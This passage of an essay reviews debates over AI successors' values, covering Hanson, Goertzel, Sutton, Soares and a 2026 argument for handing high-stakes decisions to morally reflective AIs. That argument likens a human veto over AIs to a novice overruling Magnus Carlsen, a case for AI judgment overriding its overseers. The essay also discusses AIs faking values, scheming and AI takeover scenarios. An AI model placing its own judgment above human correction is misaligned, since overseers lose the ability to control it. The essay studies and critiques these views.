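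- **All human influence comes early and then ends.** Hanson thinks there may be a long period in which people react to what AIs do and reward the behaviour they want. Vasco Grilo, who reposted the review in January 2026, pointed to the philosopher Maarten Boudry's comparison of AI to dogs, which breeders made friendly by controlling which ones reproduced. The comparison holds for as long as humans decide which AIs to build and release.

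One of the book's authors replied below *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* with an analogy about engines. Random changes to an engine's blueprint will almost certainly break it, but engineers who know what they are doing can improve it. In the same way, beings who love fun can preserve it by deliberately making other beings who love fun. Hanson asked in return whether such knowledgeable changes were any easier to make to human descendants than to AIs.

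The engine analogy answers the charge that the book condemns all change. But if, as Hanson believes, nobody has been steering the changes in human values, the analogy counts against human descendants too. Another reader argued that societies tend to change in directions that people would approve of on reflection, whereas training would leave a superintelligence with more or less random goals. If that is right, human change is at least partly reflective, and the two cases differ.

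### How far the parallel holds

In Carlsmith's reconstruction of Hanson's argument, people fear future AIs more than future humans because they expect AIs to be more likely to murder and steal, and more likely to have values that produce a worthless future. Hanson denies both claims because he thinks AIs will be more like us than the pessimists expect, and future humans will be less like us. He therefore attributes the extra fear to prejudice in favour of one's own group.

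Hanson concludes that AIs will have values similar to ours because developers design them to fill roles made for humans. Carlsmith thinks this moves too quickly, because an agent can do a job well without caring about what its employer cares about. A parable in Soares's *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?* (2025) shows how an AI might inherit human features without what makes them valuable. An AI that has learned from human text fills galaxy after galaxy with roughly human-shaped puppets. No two of them ever say the same thing, and nobody is conscious to watch. A critic of the 2012 comment added that human generations disagree about things like which god to worship, and that dismantling the Earth to make computers would be a different kind of disagreement.

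In his comment on *Cosmopolitan values don't come free*, Paul Christiano added that Hanson hardly understood Soares's position either. In Christiano's summary, Hanson thinks humans would prefer a future shaped by what they want, but should not make enormous sacrifices or keep AIs as slaves for ever to get it. Hanson also thinks humans today have benefited from ancestors who let values change, perhaps because they had no choice.

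Carlsmith finds the claim about future humans more interesting and more uncomfortable. Suppose Hanson is right that even without AI, human values will drift until they produce a future we would find worthless. Anyone who cares about the future then has a reason to try to influence human values too, but no reason to stop worrying about AI. An argument proves too much only if its further conclusions are false. If human drift really would be that bad, the argument against AI successors is sound and applies to future humans as well.

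Hanson's appeal to the past runs into a similar difficulty. He asks whether we aren't glad that the ancient Greeks did not make their descendants' values more Greek. Carlsmith replies that almost any creature is glad that nobody replaced it with a different one, and that even beings devoted to maximising suffering would be. A better test is whether the Greeks themselves would be glad of this on reflection. If Aristotle would have accepted a good argument against slavery, then preventing its abolition would have been a mistake by his own standards. But Hanson denies that reasoning did much to change values, so he cannot easily rely on this answer. Carlsmith suspects that the Greeks would be less horrified by us than Hanson supposes.

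Some of the people Hanson spoke to accepted the parallel but said that AI might change faster than other descendants. He replied that cultural change is fast too, and that he saw no reason to measure speed by the clock rather than by how much the creatures involved experience. That may be a fair measure for a civilisation of fast-thinking AIs, which might debate each change for what feels to them like centuries, but the humans who hold today's values would have only a few years to object. Hanson himself argued in his 2012 comment that faster change makes conflict worse because it increases the differences between generations that are alive together.

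A reader of Hanson's review pointed out that distant human descendants with strange values cannot murder anyone alive today. A misaligned AI could, because it would exist during their lifetimes. Yudkowsky and Soares consider the extermination of humanity a tragedy whatever comes afterwards. Parents can accept that their children will live by other values without accepting that their children may kill them. Hanson's comparison with descendants doesn't answer this objection, so he has to rely on the law.

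### The drift Hanson fears

Hanson does not welcome every change in values. At a seminar summarised by the Foresight Institute, he called value drift normal and said that norms and laws probably keep the peace more robustly than trying to stop values from changing. But in 2024, according to *Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument*, he told an audience he was "scared" of where modern culture was heading.

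Hanson sets out the reason in *Our Big Oops*. Cultures improve by natural selection as long as there are many of them, they don't change too quickly and the bad ones die out. Three centuries ago there were hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures, and war, famine and disease soon removed any that adopted harmful customs. Since then they have merged into a few hundred national cultures and then into a single culture shared by the world's elites. Peace and wealth keep this culture alive whatever its customs, while activists change its norms for reasons that have little to do with survival. He compares the culture to a car whose driver can no longer see or steer well enough to stay on the road.

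He sees falling fertility as the clearest sign of trouble. If present trends continue, he expects the world's population and economy to peak and shrink, and innovation to stop. Small religious groups such as the Amish, who double in number about every twenty years, would then take over within a few centuries. At that rate, a group would grow almost 33,000-fold in three hundred years.

His view of AI fits this theory. He thinks human-level AIs would help restore selection among cultures, but only if they were free to develop their own. Yudkowsky fears something close to this freedom, since nobody would ensure that those cultures kept anything humans value.

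Hanson can accept strange AI successors and still fear modern culture because he judges both largely by whether they are adaptive, meaning able to survive and spread. He argues that "maladaptive lineages go away", so anyone who wants to achieve something through their descendants needs those descendants to last. Yudkowsky could accept adaptiveness as an instrumental value, since a civilisation that kept every human value and then died out would not produce the future he wants.

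Yudkowsky could not accept adaptiveness as the standard of a good future, because a paperclip maximiser that spread through the galaxy would be extremely adaptive. Selection may also remove things that people value for their own sake. Hanson suspects that modern culture is drifting back towards the habits of foragers, and lists more leisure, more democracy and less war among the likely effects. Many people would want to keep these even if they made a culture somewhat less adaptive. Hanson does not treat adaptiveness as the only standard either. He notes that reviving war, poverty and disease might restore selection, but counts them as severe harms.

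The more competition a civilisation faces, the more adaptive it needs to be. A singleton with good values could keep leisure, art and other things that rivals might otherwise force it to give up. Yudkowsky sees this as a reason to get one agent's values right, while Hanson would rather accept the competition than trust anyone with that much power.

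## Ben Goertzel and others who want successors' values to grow

Robin Hanson expects successors' values to change whether or not anyone wants them to, and Ben Goertzel welcomes the change. Goertzel has spent his career trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that can think and learn across as wide a range of subjects as a person. He and Yudkowsky have argued about it since 2000, when Yudkowsky visited Goertzel's company, Webmind, and urged its staff to stop or at least think harder about safety. In 2008 the Singularity Institute, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, helped fund Goertzel's OpenCog project, and for a while he held the title of director of research at the institute.

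### The "Scary Idea"

Goertzel set out his disagreement in October 2010 in *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*, a blog post that IEET, the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, also carries. The Scary Idea is that anyone who builds an advanced AGI without a provably safe design is highly likely to bring about the end of the human race. Goertzel could not find the full argument written down anywhere, so he put it together himself from four premises:

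1. A mind picked at random from all possible minds would almost certainly not be friendly to humans.
2. Human value is fragile as well as complex, so an AGI with roughly human values is likely to diverge rapidly into something with little respect for them.
3. Once an AGI reaches a certain level, it will probably improve itself so fast that humans cannot stop it (a "hard takeoff").
4. A hard takeoff will probably end badly for humans unless it starts from a provably friendly design.

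Goertzel agreed that the conclusion follows from the premises. He found the first premise fairly plausible, although he wondered whether great intelligence might bring a sense of connection with other minds. He thought a hard takeoff was possible but very unlikely before an AGI had plainly matched a highly intelligent human. He had no strong opinion on how such a takeoff would end, and expected experiments with early AGIs to show which features mattered.

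Goertzel also doubted that anyone could supply the proof. A proof about a real machine depends on the laws of physics, which scientists keep revising, and on an exact mathematical definition of "friendly", which nobody has. He had sketched a design, GOLEM, that might be provably safe, but it would need far too much computing power to build. Goertzel and Pitt (2012), in *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, added that even without a guarantee, researchers have options besides halting research and proceeding recklessly.

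Goertzel wrote, "I doubt human value is particularly fragile." He argued that human values have changed throughout history and already take many forms, and he expected them to keep changing along with AGI. A commenter on the discussion site LessWrong replied that Goertzel had misdescribed the worry. The commenter said the main danger was that programmers would find roughly human values very hard to specify, underestimate the difficulty and settle for crude substitutes, not that an AGI would start with such values and then lose them.

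Goertzel's appeal to history fairly answers the worry as he described it. If values have shifted for thousands of years and people still find life worth living, values do not collapse as soon as they start to change. His appeal does not answer the commenter, because everyone who took part in those shifts already had a human brain and upbringing, and nobody had to specify their values from scratch. It also does not settle whether a powerful optimiser with slightly wrong values would ruin the future. The variety of human cultures suggests that quite different values can support good lives, but no culture has had the power to rearrange the whole future to fit its values.

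Goertzel partly agreed with his critics about how hard human value is to specify. He called it "nebulous and fuzzy and ever-shifting" and thought people grasp it mostly through experience and empathy. He concluded that people should teach AGIs by living and working with them, while one commenter took the same facts as a reason for more caution. Another reader doubted that values are complex at all, arguing that a few simple laws might underlie moral judgements that look tangled, just as a very short formula produces the endlessly intricate Mandelbrot set.

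Goertzel proposed building artificial toddlers, robot butlers and other early AGIs, studying their ethics as well as their intelligence, and only then deciding whether to go further. The options at that point might include pausing, or building an "AGI Nanny" to watch over humanity. He also thought delay would do harm, since people would keep dying of diseases that advanced AGI could cure.

### Can a clever mind have a stupid goal?

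In *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (2012), Luke Muehlhauser, then head of the Singularity Institute, pressed Goertzel on the link between intelligence and values. They agreed that the usual definitions of intelligence measure how well an agent achieves its goals, whatever the goals are. Goertzel nevertheless felt that reshaping every molecule in the universe into an image of Mickey Mouse would be a stupid goal, "out of harmony with the Cosmos". Muehlhauser asked whose goals made it stupid. It was obviously stupid by Goertzel's goals, but sensible for an agent that wanted nothing except Mickey Mouse images.

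Goertzel then moved from what is possible to what is likely. He suspected that a superintelligence built to calculate the digits of pi would end up with some less idiotic goal. Muehlhauser could not see why it would consider its own goal idiotic. One reader suggested that its makers might shut it down and build something more useful. That could well happen, but the goal would then disappear because of the makers' values, not the machine's intelligence.

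Goertzel returned to the subject in *Why "Everyone Dies" Gets AGI All Wrong*, his reply to Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book. He grants that a randomly chosen mind would probably not care about humans, but points out that nobody will choose one at random. He says people will build "mind children" that start with some version of human values and the purpose of serving at least some humans. This leaves open how close to human values the mind children will be and how close they need to be, as does the same objection to Yudkowsky's premise about most possible minds.

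He also argues that intelligence and compassion tend to go together. Mammals are generally more intelligent than reptiles and show more warmth, and humans extend compassion more widely than most other mammals. But mammals also nurse their young, so a history of parental care may explain the warmth better than intelligence does. His other example is that developers can influence language models' behavior through training. This shows that values can be taught, but if a model's values depend on its training, intelligence alone does not supply them.

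By 2026 he had conceded much of this. In a debate with the podcaster Liron Shapira, *Ben Goertzel Wants to Build AGI Even FASTER*, he called the idea that intelligence can accompany any goal "dishonest and misleading", but granted that it is probably true in principle. He had tried and failed to convince himself that an AGI that started out nasty would probably become compassionate.

### Learning human values and outgrowing them

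Goertzel's most careful account of how machines might acquire human values consists of two theses. He explained them in a 2015 essay for IEET and published them in a 2016 paper, *Infusing Advanced AGIs with Human-Like Value Systems*.

Goertzel's Value Learning Thesis says that an AGI will very probably adopt human values sincerely if people teach it those values consistently, in real situations, as its intelligence grows to the human level, and if it has little computing power to spare beyond what it needs to do as they ask. He thinks faking the values would be harder than adopting them. Human values are so complicated and interconnected that pretending to hold them would be like maintaining an enormous web of lies. People who immerse themselves in a foreign culture likewise often end up adopting it for real.

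Yudkowsky treats the complexity of value as a danger, but in this argument it is a safeguard. The argument's weakness is that an AGI could sincerely hold values that match human ones in every situation its teachers thought to try but differ elsewhere, like the proxies that pass a test in the work of Cross and colleagues. Such an AGI would have no web of lies to maintain. The safeguard also depends on computing power being scarce, which would soon change if the AGI became superintelligent.

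The Value Evolution Thesis covers what happens once the AGI starts to improve itself. Goertzel assumes that it has human-like values, that it studies each change beforehand and reverses any that turn out badly, and that it accepts "substrate independence", the view that a mind's patterns matter more than the material it runs on. He predicts that the range of minds it might turn into will closely resemble the range that humans with the same values would produce by carefully upgrading their own brains.

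Goertzel does not expect either process to preserve today's values. Each new version may be acceptable to the one before, but the small changes add up, and the latest minds may seem "bizarre, outrageous or incomprehensible" to their distant predecessors. He accepts that reflective change can become drift in this way. He thinks present values would look archaic in a thousand years even if nobody built an AGI, and that it is unreasonable to ask for a stronger kind of human-friendliness.

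The thesis compares two futures without showing that either is good. Goertzel considers the possibility that tiny initial differences between humans and AGIs grow into enormous ones, as in chaotic systems. He replies that differences between humans would then grow in the same way, so both processes would produce widely different minds and the thesis could still be true. But if most of the resulting futures are worthless, it doesn't help that humans would have reached them too.

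His own mathematical work raises a similar doubt. In *Approximate Goal Preservation Under Recursive Self-Improvement* (2020), he imagines an AGI whose goal includes improving that goal while keeping to its spirit. This yields a series of goals in which small errors might accumulate. He tentatively suggests that the series settles down, so that each goal eventually differs very little from the next. He compares it to the stages in drawing a Koch snowflake, a fractal whose first few outlines differ visibly while later ones are almost identical. But the series settles late, and he knew of no reason to rule out radical "goal drift" before then in an AGI that starts from human-like goals.

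Goertzel's *Metagoals Endowing Self-Modifying AGI Systems with Goal Stability or Moderated Goal Evolution* (2024) develops the idea of metagoals, which are goals about how an agent's other goals may change. It looks for a fixed point, a combination of goals and metagoals that further revision barely changes. An AGI that lets its goals evolve within limits has to predict how altered versions of itself would behave, so Goertzel expects it to have more reason to understand itself than one that keeps its goals fixed.

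A fixed point can be stable without being good, as with a paperclip maximiser that refuses to learn to love music. Goertzel acknowledges this problem in *Goals That Grow Back*, where he asks whether the persistence of a mind's values is the same as goodness, "or just stubbornness".

### Whose standard makes the change good?

Goertzel usually answers that a good future contains joy, growth and choice for all sentient beings. In the 2015 essay he suspects that nearly all superintelligences will converge on values of this kind. He adds that these universal values are very abstract and probably include many specific value systems that people today would find abhorrent. If so, people today could not judge from the convergence whether to welcome the result.

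In 2020 Goertzel tried to find a standard that does not depend on what a mind values. He calls a value system coherent if the best state of any whole consists of the best states of its parts. Living for the pleasure of the moment fails this test, because the most pleasant life usually includes some unpleasant hours. Human values mostly fail it too. Goertzel speculates that coherent systems are more efficient and will therefore come to dominate. But a paperclip maximiser also passes the test, because by its standard the best arrangement of two separate galaxies is simply the best arrangement of each.

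Coherence is therefore not enough to make a future good, and Goertzel does not rely on it alone. He wants early AGIs to have goals of compassion, love and mutual aid, and he rejects world domination as a goal. In a 2002 essay, he wrote that by a "positive" force in the universe he meant one "in accordance with Ben Goertzel's value system". This is a human standard and not far from Yudkowsky's, though Goertzel is more willing to give up the details. Joy requires consciousness, compassion is a form of sympathy, and growth serves much of the purpose that boredom serves for Yudkowsky.

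### Handing decisions to reflective AIs

A newer argument for letting successors' values change starts from Yudkowsky's side of the dispute. In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, Bentham's Bulldog (2026) argues that humanity should eventually give most high-stakes decisions to AIs that revise their values in response to moral arguments. Bentham's Bulldog is the pen name of a utilitarian blogger who wrote the essay as a visiting scholar at Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI.

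The essay compares three kinds of future. In an optimal world, the right values shape everything. In a compromise world, a bargain among reasonable moral views does. In an unguided world, nobody aims at what is best, much as now. Bentham's Bulldog guesses that a compromise world has less than 10% of the value of an optimal one, and an unguided world less than 10% of the value of a compromise, so an unguided world would achieve less than 1% of what was possible. Reflective AIs would probably bring about the optimal world if there are objective moral truths and the compromise world if there are not. Humans left in charge would probably bring about the unguided one.

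These figures are guesses, but the reasoning behind them comes from *Better Futures*, a series that Forethought published in 2025. In Bentham's Bulldog's summary, the series claims that a large share of the future's expected value lies in the few worlds that come close to the best. Population ethics, the study of how many people there should be and how well off, illustrates how this could happen. Totalists want the greatest possible sum of well-being, even if it is spread thinly over vast numbers of people. Critical-level theorists think an extra life improves the world only if that life is good enough. A totalist might think the critical-level theorist's ideal world has about 1% of the achievable value, while the critical-level theorist might think the totalist's ideal world is worse than nothing.

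Yudkowsky and Bentham's Bulldog thus agree that it is easy to miss out on nearly all value. Yudkowsky mainly fears that successors will lose what humans care about, while Bentham's Bulldog fears that they will keep it, including its mistakes. Most past societies practised or tolerated things that now seem monstrous, and it would be suspicious if ours were the first that did not. People today give little thought to the suffering of wild animals and might give as little to digital minds, which could one day vastly outnumber humans. If value is fragile, making one such mistake permanent could eliminate almost all of the future's value.

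Yudkowsky does not want to freeze present values either, so the disagreement is about who should do the reflecting. Bentham's Bulldog argues that values will change a great deal over long periods unless somebody locks them in, and that without guidance, the values that spread best will be the ones that last. On this view, humans who merely consulted wise AIs would ignore the most important advice because they would like it least. Letting them overrule the AIs would be like giving a novice a veto over Magnus Carlsen's chess moves.

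Chess, however, has an agreed way to tell who has won. If an AI recommends something that horrifies everyone, people will need some way to tell moral insight from a malfunction. Bentham's Bulldog therefore sets conditions for the handoff:

- There must be strong evidence that the AIs are not secretly scheming.
- They must be good at philosophy and willing to change their minds.
- They must not want to lock in whatever they currently value.
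- Their preferences must be stable enough to change only for good reasons.
- They must be intelligent enough for the decisions they are given, and far more intelligent than humans before they take over most of them.
- They must first have done well at lower-stakes work, such as running a company.

Surveys of professional philosophers and specially designed benchmarks could test the AIs' philosophical ability. These tests would be most reliable on questions where philosophers already agree, but the case for handoff depends on questions where they don't. If there are no moral truths to find, the AIs would follow a kind of parliament in which each moral theory's share of votes equals the share of humans who would accept it after ideal reflection. This standard is explicitly based on human judgment, and defining ideal reflection requires Yudkowsky's metamorals.

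The estimates also give every faction a strong motive to seize control of the AIs. A reader who does not believe in objective values is supposed to take "the right set of values" to mean their own, and for that reader a compromise would be worth less than a tenth of getting their own way. Bentham's Bulldog suggests an international project to build the AIs, or a rule that AIs from several companies must agree on a plan before it goes ahead. Another suggested bargain would leave humans the solar system and a large share of other resources while AIs decided what to do with the rest. People would stay in charge of their surroundings, but most of what the future contained would still depend on the AIs' values.

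### Successors have to be made to care

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, in which machines learn from rewards, relies more on the claim that succession is inevitable. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he argued that AIs or AI-enhanced humans will succeed today's humans. His reasons were that no single authority directs humanity, that researchers will work out how intelligence operates, that they will not stop at the human level, and that the most intelligent agents will gain power over time. He suggested that people could think of such successors as their offspring and take pride in them. But even if succession is inevitable, the successor might not deserve that pride, because a paperclip maximiser could also gain power by being the most intelligent agent.

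Nate Soares argues in *Cosmopolitan values don't come free* that concern for others will not appear in an artificial mind by itself. His point applies to all these proposals, and a wish to do what is morally right will not appear by itself either. Bentham's Bulldog unintentionally gives good evidence for this by observing that many people conclude that eating meat is wrong, or that they should give most of their money to charity, and then carry on as before. If humans can recognise a moral truth and not act on it, an AI could too.

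Bentham's Bulldog largely accepts Soares's point. They think it would be "extremely bad" to give control to an AI with alien values, and would hand over control only to an aligned one. They are more hopeful than Soares about achieving alignment, and guess that fairly soon after advanced AI arrives, people will be able to check whether it has worked.

Goertzel accepts it too. In the debate with Shapira, he says that developers should put compassion among an AGI's top-level goals from the start and then raise it well. He compares this to bringing up children and considers the task no harder than other major feats of engineering, though he says the mainstream AI industry isn't doing it. The comparison assumes a lot because, as he acknowledges, children are born with a capacity for compassion that upbringing draws out, and engineers would have to build that capacity into an AGI.

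The timing also makes his plan harder to carry out. Goertzel now expects human-level AGI by about 2029 and an enormous leap in ability within six to twelve months after that. He says he has shown mathematically that a compassionate superintelligence of the right design would probably stay compassionate as it modified itself, but he has no such result for an AGI only about as intelligent as a human. His team's experimental agent, OmegaClaw, is far weaker than that. It has sometimes misunderstood what people wanted or broken itself by rewriting its own code, so it now tests changes on a copy first. In 2010 Goertzel hoped to study early AGIs at leisure, but he may now have only months to do so, at the stage where he is least able to predict what their values will become.
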